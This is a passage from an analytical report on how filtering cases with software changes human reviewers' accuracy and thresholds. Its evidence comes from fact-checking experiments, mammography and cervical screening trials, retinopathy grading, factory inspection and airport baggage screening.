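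*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) makes the most detailed argument for filtering. People recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had information that the estimate didn't reflect. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. They did worse mainly because they trusted their own information too much, but they also spent less time on statements when the estimate was close to 0% or 100%.

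The best arrangement was therefore to let the software decide those statements and give people the rest. In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested this arrangement on 2,000 other people.

| Who judges the statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the software's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| Software alone | 73.3% |
| Software if confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
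| Software if confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

The last arrangement also cut the average human time per statement, across all statements, from about 45 seconds to 20. Once the software had handled the high-confidence cases, showing people the estimate had negligible benefit.

The statements that were hard for people were fairly different from those that were hard for the software. The correlation between their assessments was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. In the model at the start of this section, a correlation of 0.2 lowers d′ only from 2 to 1.8. A plausible reason for the low correlation is that people had information the software lacked. GPT-4o had no internet access, while participants in the first stage reported using outside sources for 64% of statements. In the wildlife study, by contrast, people and software had only the same image.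 A moderator who can read the whole conversation around a post may therefore do better on deferred cases than one who sees only the text the classifier scored.

### Would a change in skill have shown up?

The fact-checking experiment could have detected a large, immediate change in people's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used people's answers on the full range of statements to predict how each arrangement would perform. For the best arrangement, they predicted 74.8% accuracy and observed 74.9%. Because people judged about 45% of the statements, this gap implies that their own accuracy differed from the prediction by about 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of one or two points. The result was similar when the analysis included only the first arrangement each person encountered.

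A slow change would not have shown up in this experiment. Each person judged only eight statements under each arrangement, far fewer than the two or three dozen recent cases on which people seem to base their criterion. They also learned the correct answer after every statement, and prompt feedback prevents the kind of drift that occurred with the blue dots. The mix barely changed either, with true statements making up 65% of the full set and 57% of the filtered one when people didn't see individual estimates, and participants knew both figures. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while misses rise and false alarms fall. The experiment is good evidence about how to divide up a set of cases, but it can't show how someone will perform after months on a filtered queue without feedback.

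Better software also reduces what people can add. In the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and was right on 86.4% of statements alone. They predict that the best arrangement would now give people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and that its advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The prediction assumes that people respond equally well to an estimate of, say, 60% whichever model produced it. That may be optimistic. Software that can search the web uses many of the same sources as people, so the statements for which its estimates are still uncertain are probably harder for people too.

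### Why a case is hard

Whether more effort helps depends on why a case is difficult. Some cases lack the necessary information. Wildlife cameras often take three pictures in a row, and volunteers sometimes gave all three the same label, so an image labelled as containing an animal may show only grass because the animal had already left the frame. Bondi and colleagues found three such errors in a sample of 400 images. A reviewer would need to see the other two pictures, because looking longer at the empty one won't help. Similarly, a doctor may need another scan, and a moderator may need to know whom a post is addressing.

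In other cases, the image contains the information but it is hard to see, as with a camouflaged animal or a herd on the horizon. Extra time, magnification or a second look can help. If people did concentrate harder after learning that the software had deferred an image, these are the images where the effort could have helped.

In a third group, the rule itself is unclear. Two moderators may fully understand an insult and still disagree about whether it counts as harassment. More thought may make each of them surer without bringing them closer to agreement. Someone with authority over the rule has to decide what it covers. Such cases can also make software look worse than it is. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference labels, a problem which the section on measurement covers.

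Any of these problems can produce a score near 0.5, so a filtered queue can contain all of them. Reviewers' answers can help distinguish them. If the same person gives different answers when a case comes back, it is probably hard to perceive. If several people each stick to their answer but disagree with one another, they probably interpret the rule differently. If they change their minds after seeing more context, the case lacked information. An organisation could have a few reviewers judge a sample of deferred cases twice, adding context the second time for half the cases. It could then use the results to decide whether to spend money on more time per case, better access to information or clearer rules.

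## Medical screening in which software removes normal cases

Radiologists who read a list with an unusually high share of cancers find more of them, but they also recall many more healthy women for further tests. The most direct test of this used 758 old screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half came from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half from women who stayed healthy. In the original screening, between 2010 and 2013, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. Three other breast radiologists later repeated this procedure on the selected mammograms.

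| | Original screening | Enriched list |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 232 of 379 | 307 of 379 |
| Healthy women recalled | 6 of 379 | 124 of 379 |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% |

In a second session, the same radiologists had advice from an AI system, and their sensitivity fell to 75% while their specificity rose to 86%. The researchers had set the AI system to match the specificity of ordinary screening.

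Nobody told the three radiologists how many of the women had cancer. The researchers think they gradually noticed that cancer was common and unintentionally lowered their threshold. This is plausible for people who recognise many cancers with confidence, because they can tell from their own answers how common cancer is. People in the galaxy experiment, who were much less sure of the categories, instead became stricter about whichever class was in the majority.

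The two readings also differed in ways other than prevalence. The three radiologists couldn't see earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms. A shadow that hasn't changed for years is usually harmless, so a reader who can't see the older images has more reason to recall the woman. The missing information could explain some of the extra false alarms, but it shouldn't have helped the radiologists find more cancers. They were also different people from the original readers, and their decisions didn't affect any patient. In the Boston study described earlier, where six radiologists reread cases from their own clinic, sensitivity rose by a similar amount but false alarms rose only from 20% to 27%. Something other than prevalence may therefore account for much of the rise in false alarms from 2% to 33% at Karolinska.

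Real triage would also leave a much smaller proportion of cancers in the queue than the Karolinska experiment did. In the Norwegian example, prevalence would have reached only 2.3%, and even among examinations with the highest score, only about 6% had a cancer that screening detected. By the formula for the best criterion, a rise in prevalence from 0.7% to 2.3% requires only about a quarter of the shift that a rise from 0.7% to 50% does. The Karolinska experiment is therefore decent evidence of the direction in which radiologists shift their criterion, but little evidence of how far they would shift it under triage.

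### What triage simulations assume

Many estimates of the effects of triage come from simulations. Researchers run the software on old examinations with known outcomes, treat the low-scoring ones as unread, and count the cancers among them. For the remaining examinations, they reuse the radiologists' original decisions. Those radiologists were reading the full list, so the researchers are assuming that they would have made the same decisions on a filtered one.

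Some simulations also use old decisions to represent readings that never took place. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* tests a plan for tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and shows the breast in thin slices. Radiologists would read the full scan only for high-risk women, and a flat image computed from the scan for everyone else. The data came from 14,772 women in an earlier trial, but nobody in that trial had read such computed images, so the researchers substituted readings of ordinary mammograms. They also used the first of two readers to represent someone reading alone, though radiologists may decide differently when they know a colleague will also read the examination.

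RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes a Danish study that tested three uses of AI, including triage, on more than 249,000 past mammograms. A sample that large gives a precise estimate of how radiologists behave on an unfiltered list, but not of how they behave after software removes the normal cases.

The assumption also limits the possible results. If software only clears examinations and every other decision stays the same, the women recalled after filtering are a subset of those recalled before, so recalls and detected cancers can't rise. Simulations can still estimate how many known cancers the software would discard, because that number doesn't depend on how radiologists read the remaining examinations. But they can't show whether radiologists would make up for those losses, or add to them, by reading the remaining examinations differently.

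Running the software in a working clinic isn't enough to solve this problem either. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which an AI tool operated live in British screening. Two people still read every mammogram, and neither they nor the person who settled their disagreements could see the AI's result. The AI could only prompt an additional review of women whom the readers had decided not to recall. This cautious design couldn't show how the first two readers would behave on a shorter, higher-risk list.

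### A Swedish trial in which radiologists knew the risk

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

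| | Double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 25.5% | 30.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial didn't test a filtered queue. It is relevant to thresholds because the researchers deliberately tried to move them by showing radiologists the risk score in the worklist and beside the image. Hernström and colleagues call the intended effect a "beneficial bias" and cite the Boston study as grounds for it. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was more likely.

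The overall results fit that plan. Readers found more cancers at the same specificity, which can happen when they are stricter with low-risk women and more liberal with high-risk women. A more liberal threshold for everyone would have lowered specificity. However, the software also marked suspicious spots on images with scores of 8 and above, and these marks could have produced the same result without any change in threshold.

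Comparing recall rates at each risk score would help to separate these explanations. The software did not score the control group's examinations during the trial, but researchers could run it on the stored images. If knowing the risk made radiologists stricter, they should have recalled fewer healthy women with low scores than the control group's radiologists did. The number of readers would also affect this comparison, because low-scoring examinations had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group. Examinations with a score of 10 had two readers in both groups, so comparing them would avoid this problem, though the groups would still differ in the marks shown to readers.

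The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the score. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged this way.

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. This prevents differences between radiologists from biasing the comparison. But if they carried a threshold over from one session to the next, as people did with skin lesions, the results would understate the difference between the two ways of reading.

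Hernström and colleagues also suggest that radiologists improved as they got used to the AI and learned what happened to the women they recalled. An interim analysis in 2023 covered the first 80,033 women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives its counts as 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a ratio of 1.2. Subtracting these from the final counts leaves 94 and 59 among the remaining women, a ratio of about 1.6. The increase may reflect learning, but the later group had so few cancers that it could easily be chance.

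The sensitivities of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it also need careful interpretation, because they were calculated on different sets of cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, so without AI most of the additional ones would not have been diagnosed within the follow-up period. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. The difference in interval cancers was also compatible with chance. Gommers and colleagues conclude that reading with AI was no worse by that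 measure, within the margin they had set in advance.

### A Spanish trial in which two-thirds of examinations went unread

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes much closer to a filtered queue. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in March 2026. The trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 and compared a new strategy with ordinary double reading. In the new strategy, software classified low-risk examinations as normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

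The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women (p < 0.001), and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Such a small difference in detection could not be this statistically significant between separate groups of women, so the same examinations must have gone through both strategies.

Recalls rose even though filtering alone can only remove them, so at least 0.7% of the women, or about 220, must have been recalled under the new strategy but not under ordinary reading. A simulation that reused the old decisions could not have produced this result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes an earlier simulation in the same programme that predicted a 16.7% fall in recalls, even though the software in it also recalled some highly suspicious cases automatically.

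The real number of new recalls was probably higher than 220. If the unread examinations would have produced a sixth of the recalls under ordinary reading, roughly as in the simulation, they would have accounted for about 250. The radiologists would then have had to add about 470 recalls among the remaining women to reach the new total. They found about 31 more cancers overall, or roughly one for every 15 added recalls, whereas about one in eight of all recalled women had cancer under either strategy. A more liberal threshold would produce this lower yield, because every radiologist would already recall the women whose cancers are easiest to detect.

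But these results can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the radiologists also had AI support. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) had studied that support in the same programme without removing any examinations, in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. According to Hernström and colleagues, detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, compared with similar women screened earlier. So AI support can raise both figures without a filter. In the later trial, recalls on ordinary mammograms rose by more (1.3 percentage points) and detection by less (1.6 per 1,000). A more liberal threshold on the filtered list could explain that pattern, but so could differences between the years and the two study designs.

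Some evidence also counts against prevalence as the main cause. Detection and recalls rose for ordinary mammograms but stayed level for tomosynthesis, although the filter cut the workload by a similar amount for both (62.1% and 65.5%). If radiologists were simply reacting to a higher share of cancers, recalls should have risen for both. However, recalls might not rise for tomosynthesis because it makes many cancers easier to distinguish from overlapping tissue. That raises d′, so the best criterion moves less for the same change in prevalence, and fewer cases lie close enough to it for the decision to change.

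An informative follow-up would have radiologists read the same remaining examinations with the same AI support, but with the low-risk examinations mixed back in for half of the sessions. Any difference in performance on the remaining examinations would then come from removing the low-risk ones.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures from other programmes, in Denmark and Germany, that show how much recalls can vary when programmes add AI.

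| Programme | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 5.0 → 6.4 | 1.9% → 2.1% |
| Germany | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% |
| Denmark | 7.0 → 8.2 | down by about 20% |
| Córdoba, low-risk examinations unread | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% |

Detection rose in every programme, but recalls rose in some, fell in others and hardly changed in the rest. A programme that recalls many women has more false alarms to eliminate, and each programme combined scores, marks and numbers of readers differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, calculates an average effect on detection for three prospective trials but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. The same caution applies to thresholds. An operator can't assume that the typical effect of AI triage on radiologists will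 hold in their own clinic.

### Cervical slides and the fields that software selects

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer began automating long before current AI. A trained reader, called a cytoscreener, normally examines a whole slide of cells under a microscope. Automated systems select the parts of the slide most likely to contain abnormal cells and move the microscope to them. These systems filter within a case, so the slide stays in the queue but the cytoscreener doesn't need to look at most of its normal cells.

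In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested two such systems in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. Staff read 48,271 slides both manually and with automation, and another 24,566 only manually. They didn't know which of the manual slides would also get an automated reading. Because the two methods were compared on the same slides, differences in slide difficulty could not affect the comparison. Few studies of filtering have this control.

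Readers with automation got through an estimated 60–80% more slides a day, but they found 92% as many of the precancerous changes serious enough to treat (95% confidence interval 85–95%). Their specificity was 0.6% higher. In most of the missed cases, the system had shown the abnormal cells to the reader, who passed over them.

The trial's cost tables suggest that readers applied a stricter threshold with automation. Readers reported about 4.5% of slides as abnormal with automation and 5.6% without. Sensitivity fell by 6.3 percentage points, which implies about 79% for manual reading and 72% with automation. Assuming false-alarm rates of a few per cent, c would have risen by around 0.15 and d′ would have fallen by about 0.1. These rough estimates suggest that readers mainly became more cautious and lost only a little skill.

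It's less clear what made the readers cautious, because MAVARIC wasn't designed to separate the possible causes. When every field looks somewhat suspicious, a mildly abnormal cell may stand out less than it would on an ordinary slide, as range-frequency theory predicts. Readers also worked faster and saw less of the surrounding slide. They generally found automated reading more monotonous and preferred the manual method.

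One of the two systems also filtered whole slides, marking 22% of them as needing "no further review". These slides contained only 3.1% of the serious changes that the trial detected. Kitchener and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been below 1% if the laboratory had used this option only for routine samples, leaving out women already under investigation. They recommended against automation-assisted reading but considered the "no further review" option very reliable. At the prices of the time, the total cost per slide fell only from £5.29 to £5.01, because staff costs fell from £2.63 to £1.39 but preparation costs rose from £2.66 to £3.62.

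Those results describe only the slides that the system set aside, not how people would read the remaining slides after months of working without the removed ones. Such a mild filter should have little effect on thresholds anyway. Removing 22% of slides and 3.1% of the serious changes raises prevalence by about a quarter, which would lower the best criterion by less than 0.1 with a d′ of 2.5.

Newer software seems to help cytoscreeners more. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) describes assisted and manual reading as equal overall, with mixed results across studies. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which readers were more sensitive and much faster with a deep-learning system than with a microscope alone, at similar specificity. MAVARIC's 8%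 loss is therefore not an estimate of how current software would perform, but it does show that people can miss abnormalities even when software shows them the right part of the image.

High agreement between people and software is harder to interpret. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* reports that in a study of 0.7 million Chinese women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal classifications. If nearly all of these women were normal, a cytologist who always agreed with the software without looking would also be right close to 100% of the time. To check whether the software can safely clear slides, a laboratory needs biopsies or later diagnoses for some of the women the software cleared, or at least readings by people who don't know its classification.

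### More than a decade of filtering in Scotland

Among these programmes, Scotland's has used a routine filter the longest. Its health service regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes to check for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015) describes three levels of grading. The first separates images with disease from those without, and software does most of this by detecting microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Optometrists or nurses grade the remaining images at the second level, and ophthalmologists at the third make the final decision on hospital referral.

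The software went into use in 2011 or 2012. According to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*, it identifies about 40% of patients as needing no further grading until their next appointment. If almost everyone with retinopathy is among the patients left for human graders, the disease is about 1.7 times as common in that group as among all patients. In early Scottish tests, the software flagged 97.9% of patients with disease serious enough to refer, and manual graders caught 99.1%. The difference was not significant. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* tested the software on 8,271 people in South London, where it flagged at least 98% of those with referable disease and would have cut the manual workload by 26–38%, depending on the settings.

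These evaluations compare the software with people. No published study seems to have compared the Scottish graders' own hit and false-alarm rates before and after the software took over the normal images, though the programme has collected much of the data needed to do so. In 2008 and 2010, before the software arrived, graders across Scotland judged the same set of 100 images. Median sensitivity was 92.5% both times, and median specificity rose from 86% to 88%. Individual graders' sensitivities ranged from about 60% to 100%. Zachariah and colleagues report that after the software was in use, every grader still had to grade 100 test images a year, and ophthalmologists checked another 500 random images from each grader's work.

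Repeating some of the original 100 images in a yearly test would show whether graders had become better or worse at judging the same material. It would be important to follow the same graders over time, because they differ so much. The 500 images from daily work would show more about the threshold graders use outside a test. But second-level graders now get these images from a filtered queue, so a drop in their accuracy could simply mean that the images had become harder.

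The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an eye on diabetes* reports that in April 2026 eye screening in the rest of the UK still relied entirely on human graders, so those graders could also serve as a comparison group for Scotland's. Researchers could mix the same photographs, unannounced, into the daily work of graders in Scotland and England. A single comparison would be hard to interpret because the two countries train and organise their staff separately. But if an English programme then introduced automated grading, researchers could repeat the exercise and see whether its graders' thresholds changed while those of Scottish graders did not.

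## Machine inspection followed by human inspection in factories and airports

Many factories check every product with a machine and have a person look again at the items it flags. The system then rejects a defective item only if the machine flags it and the person agrees. Its hit rate is therefore the product of two hit rates, and its false-alarm rate is the product of two false-alarm rates:

system hit rate = machine's hit rate × person's hit rate on flagged items

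system false-alarm rate = machine's false-alarm rate × person's false-alarm rate on flagged items

Suppose the machine catches 97% of defects and flags 20% of good items, while the person rejects 80% of the defective items they see and 10% of the good ones. The table compares this arrangement with three others. For simplicity, it assumes that the person performs equally well on all items and that the person and the machine make errors independently.

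| Who can reject an item | Defects caught | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 97% | 20% |
| Person alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 77.6% | 2% |
| Either is enough | 99.4% | 28% |

If the machine and the person must both agree to reject an item, the person removes nine-tenths of the machine's false alarms but can't recover the 3% of defects that the machine passed. The human check mainly makes the system less willing to reject items, raising the criterion from −0.5 to about 0.65, while d′ rises only from 2.7 to about 2.8.

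In a batch of 10,000 items with 100 defects, the machine would flag 97 defective items and 1,980 good ones. The person would then clear 1,782 of the good items, but also about 19 of the defective ones. With the three that the machine missed, about 22 defective items would leave the factory. The machine would have flagged most of those 22, though a manager who saw them might think the factory needed a better machine.

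Compared with throwing away everything the machine flags, the human check saves about 92 good items for every defective item it releases. Ignoring labour costs, the check is worthwhile if shipping a defective item costs less than about 92 times as much as wasting a good one. That may be the case for a cheap toy with a scratch, but is unlikely for a contaminated medicine.

The formulas don't require the machine and the person to make errors independently, as long as the person's rates are measured on flagged items. Rates from a test on ordinary items can mislead if the good items that a machine flags also look suspicious to people, as in the earlier model of shared difficulty.

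### Inspectors and the defect rate

Researchers studied the effect of rare targets on factory inspectors decades before the experiments with simulated luggage. Harris, in *Effect of defect rate on inspection accuracy* (1968), and Fox and Haslegrave, in *Industrial inspection efficiency and the probability of a defect occurring* (1969), both found that inspectors caught a smaller share of defects when defects were rarer.

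Some of the benefit of better manufacturing can be lost at inspection if inspectors miss a larger share of defects when defects are rarer. Suppose a factory halves its defect rate from 2% to 1%, and its inspectors' hit rate falls from 85% to 75%. The number of defective items shipped per 10,000 made would fall from 30 to 25. If the hit rate had stayed at 85%, it would have fallen to 15.

A machine placed before the inspectors instead raises the defect rate they see, from 1% to 4.7% in the example above. The inspectors' hit rate would then have to rise only from 80% to 82.5% for the two stages together to catch as many defects as the inspectors did alone. That seems achievable, since volunteers in the 2005 baggage experiment did much better when tools were more common. But the inspectors' items may also become harder, which the volunteers' images did not.

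In *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (1983), Drury and Sinclair compared human inspectors with a prototype machine at finding flaws in small steel cylinders. Neither did outstandingly well, but the humans did better overall. The machine could locate most flaws but was poor at deciding which ones mattered.

This suggests giving the search to a machine and the decision to a person. Hou, Lin and Drury explored such divisions in *An empirical study of hybrid inspection systems and allocation of inspection functions* (1993), where either a person or a computer can perform each function. In terms of the two thresholds described earlier, a machine that shows inspectors where to look prevents the misses that occur when they stop searching too soon, but not those that occur when they see a flaw and dismiss it.

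### Checking the flags on circuit boards

In electronics factories, after a production line has placed and soldered the components, an automated optical inspection machine photographs each circuit board and checks whether parts are missing, crooked or badly soldered. An operator at a verification station then sees a close-up of each spot the machine flagged and either confirms the defect, which sends the board to repair, or dismisses it as a "false call". The operator doesn't see the unflagged spots, though later electrical tests may reveal defects there.

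Even a very low false-alarm rate per solder joint can create a lot of work for the operator, because a board has so many joints. Suppose each board has 1,000 joints, and the machine wrongly flags one good joint in 1,000. If these errors are independent, about 63% of good boards will have at least one false alarm. If 50 joints per million are defective and the machine catches 97% of them, 1,000 boards will produce about 1,000 false alarms and 48 or 49 correct flags. Fewer than 5% of the flags the operator reviews will be real defects.

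An operator who confirms 80% of the real defects would release about ten defects per 1,000 boards, while the machine would miss one or two. These figures are illustrative, but the operator will account for a large share of the misses whenever the machine's hit rate is much higher than the operator's.

False calls also tend to repeat. If a supplier delivers a resistor in a slightly different colour, the machine may flag the same harmless part on board after board. An operator who has dismissed it 200 times could easily dismiss a real defect in the same place out of habit. Unlike telling the operator to concentrate, grouping the repeated false calls and correcting the machine's settings would deal with the cause.

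A factory could instead add software that examines the flags before the operator does. Suppose it clears 80% of the false calls and mistakenly clears 2% of the real defects. The share of flags that are real would rise from about 5% to 19%, and the operator would have roughly a quarter as many flags to check. But the maximum share of defects the whole system could catch would drop from 97% to about 95%. The system would catch more defects than before only if the operator's hit rate rose from 80% to more than about 81.6%.

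Factories can use stored images to find out which stage is failing. When a later test reveals a bad joint, the factory can check whether the inspection machine had flagged it. If it had, the operator wrongly released the joint, and making the machine more sensitive could worsen the problem by adding false calls.

### Looking again at rejected medicines

Manufacturers of injectable medicines inspect every vial or syringe for particles, cracks and other faults. An automated machine typically spins the container and stops it abruptly, so the liquid keeps moving and cameras can distinguish drifting particles from marks on the glass. Air bubbles also drift, which is one reason machines reject good containers. Because the contents may be valuable, a manufacturer may want people to re-inspect containers that the machine rejected or couldn't classify.

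Whether a second inspection makes the system stricter depends on which containers receive it. Julius Knapp, who developed a widely used method for evaluating these inspections, had inspectors judge the same containers many times. A container belonged in the "reject zone" if they rejected it at least 70% of the time. Take a container that inspectors reject exactly 70% of the time, and assume that each inspection is independent:

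- With one inspection, the chance that the manufacturer rejects it is 70%.
- If a rejected container gets a second inspection and ships if it passes, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.
- If an accepted container gets the second inspection instead, the chance rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%.

A third inspection of containers that have failed twice would lower the share still rejected from 49% to 34%. A manufacturer that keeps re-inspecting its rejects will eventually ship most containers of this kind, even if every inspector works as carefully as before.

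The loss is greatest for faults that machines detect better than people do. The US Pharmacopeia's guidance on visual inspection puts a person's chance of seeing a single particle at about 40% for a 100-micrometre particle and above 95% for a 200-micrometre one. Suppose a machine rejects 80% of the vials that contain a 100-micrometre particle. If a person then re-inspects the rejected vials and makes the final decision, only about 32% of the contaminated vials will be kept out of the supply.

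The manufacturer would do much better to re-inspect only the uncertain vials. If the machine firmly rejects 60% of the contaminated vials and marks another 20% as uncertain, discarding the first group and having a person check the second would stop 68% of the contaminated vials. However, the manufacturer would also discard some good vials with bubbles, because nobody would re-inspect the first group.

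A second look can be useful if the person has information that the machine lacked. Bubbles disappear after a while, so waiting before re-inspection can settle some cases that were ambiguous when the vial had just stopped spinning. But a real particle can stick to the stopper during the wait and be hidden from view, so a clear vial at the second inspection is only weak evidence that the machine was wrong.

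### Bags that no person sees

Airports use the same kind of system for hold baggage. Automated explosives detection is standard for these bags, according to CASRA, a Swiss centre that studies security screening. Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection launches automatic object recognition* (2023) reports that hold-baggage screeners have for years used *alarm-only viewing*, in which they see an X-ray image only if the machine has raised an alarm.

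Cabin bags are harder to handle this way because screeners also have to find guns, knives and other objects that explosives detectors don't detect. Manufacturers now sell software that recognises these objects by their shape. Using both could let screeners skip the images that raise no alarm.

For X-ray machines that also detect explosives, European Union rules have in principle allowed approved prohibited-items software to analyse each image instead of a screener since April 2023. A screener must still view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566*, 2023).

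Under the rules, a screener may settle an alarm for a prohibited item to their own satisfaction, but staff must screen the bag again with an additional method after an explosives alarm. The exception is explosives detectors that airports installed before July 2023 and use without the new software. Screeners using these may dismiss an explosives alarm on the screen if they can identify the object.

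The Netherlands approved detection software from the manufacturer Smiths Detection in October 2024 (Passenger Terminal Today, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection’s automated detection algorithm*). Germany's federal police certified it in November 2025 (Bielby (2025), *Smiths Detection iCmore APIDS certified for use in German airports*). The European Civil Aviation Conference tests equipment for its member states, and its July 2026 list (ECAC (2026)) contains two systems, one from the Israeli company SeeTrue, listed in January, and the one from Smiths Detection, listed in April. Both meet Standard 1, one of three standards for this software. Passenger Terminal Today says the Dutch approval covers alarm-only screening, and SeeTrue advertises its product for the same use.

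Airports with approval may still have staff look at the other images. Frankfurt began using the software regularly in January 2026, but *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, from the airport's operator, Fraport, describes it as a tool that helps staff analyse X-ray images. Canada's screening authority, CATSA, is still testing alarm-only viewing of cabin bags at its own facility and is working with the transport ministry to start a trial at an airport, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026).

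CATSA expects the approach to focus officers' attention on higher-risk images. That is reasonable for the images they see, but the checkpoint as a whole can't catch a larger share of threats than the software flags. Real bombs are so rare that they would remain extremely rare even among the alarms. Most threats that screeners see are tests, including fake threats projected into images of real bags, which a later section covers.

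### When screeners can dismiss an alarm

Researchers at CASRA and Swiss universities have compared two ways of handling explosives alarms. In *on-screen alarm resolution*, the machine marks a suspicious area and the screener decides whether the bag needs a second search, where staff can open it or test it for traces of explosives. With an *automated decision*, every bag that sets off an alarm goes to the second search.

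*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) tested professional screeners from two international airports, comparing automated decisions and alarms shown to the screener with screening without alarms. Automated decisions gave the best detection but also slightly more false alarms. Experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well, so the alarms helped them only with bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and can look like harmless organic material. Screeners with less than a year's experience got better at detecting both complete bombs and bare explosives.

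CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports the results of a later experiment that tested 122 screeners with three different settings of the explosives detector. Here "followed" means that the screener reported a threat when the machine raised an alarm.

| Detector setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
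| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were correct, which looks like the probability matching described earlier. They followed correct alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. But with the sensitive setting, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives. CASRA calls this a *cry-wolf effect*, in which people who experience many false alarms start to ignore alarms.

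Dismissing alarms also had a benefit. The sensitive detector raised four times as many false alarms as the other two, but the screeners cleared most of them and rejected a similar share of harmless bags under all three settings. The same trade-off exists in factories, but a missed bomb is so much worse than an unnecessary search that it would take an enormous number of avoided searches to justify missing one bomb.

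Correct alarms were also far more common in the experiment than at a checkpoint. CASRA estimates that explosives, nearly all of them simulated, appear in 1–2% of the images screeners see at work. At that prevalence, about 4–8% of the sensitive detector's alarms would be correct. If screeners became correspondingly less willing to follow alarms, on-screen resolution would work much worse than in the experiment. CASRA recommends clearly instructing screeners to send every alarmed bag to a second search whenever fewer than half of the alarms are correct.

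Harder images make the problem worse. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) had professional screeners look for bombs, guns and knives hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices. The analysis included 98 screeners in three groups. One group saw the devices in separate trays without alarms, another in trays with alarms, and the third inside packed bags with alarms. The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs.

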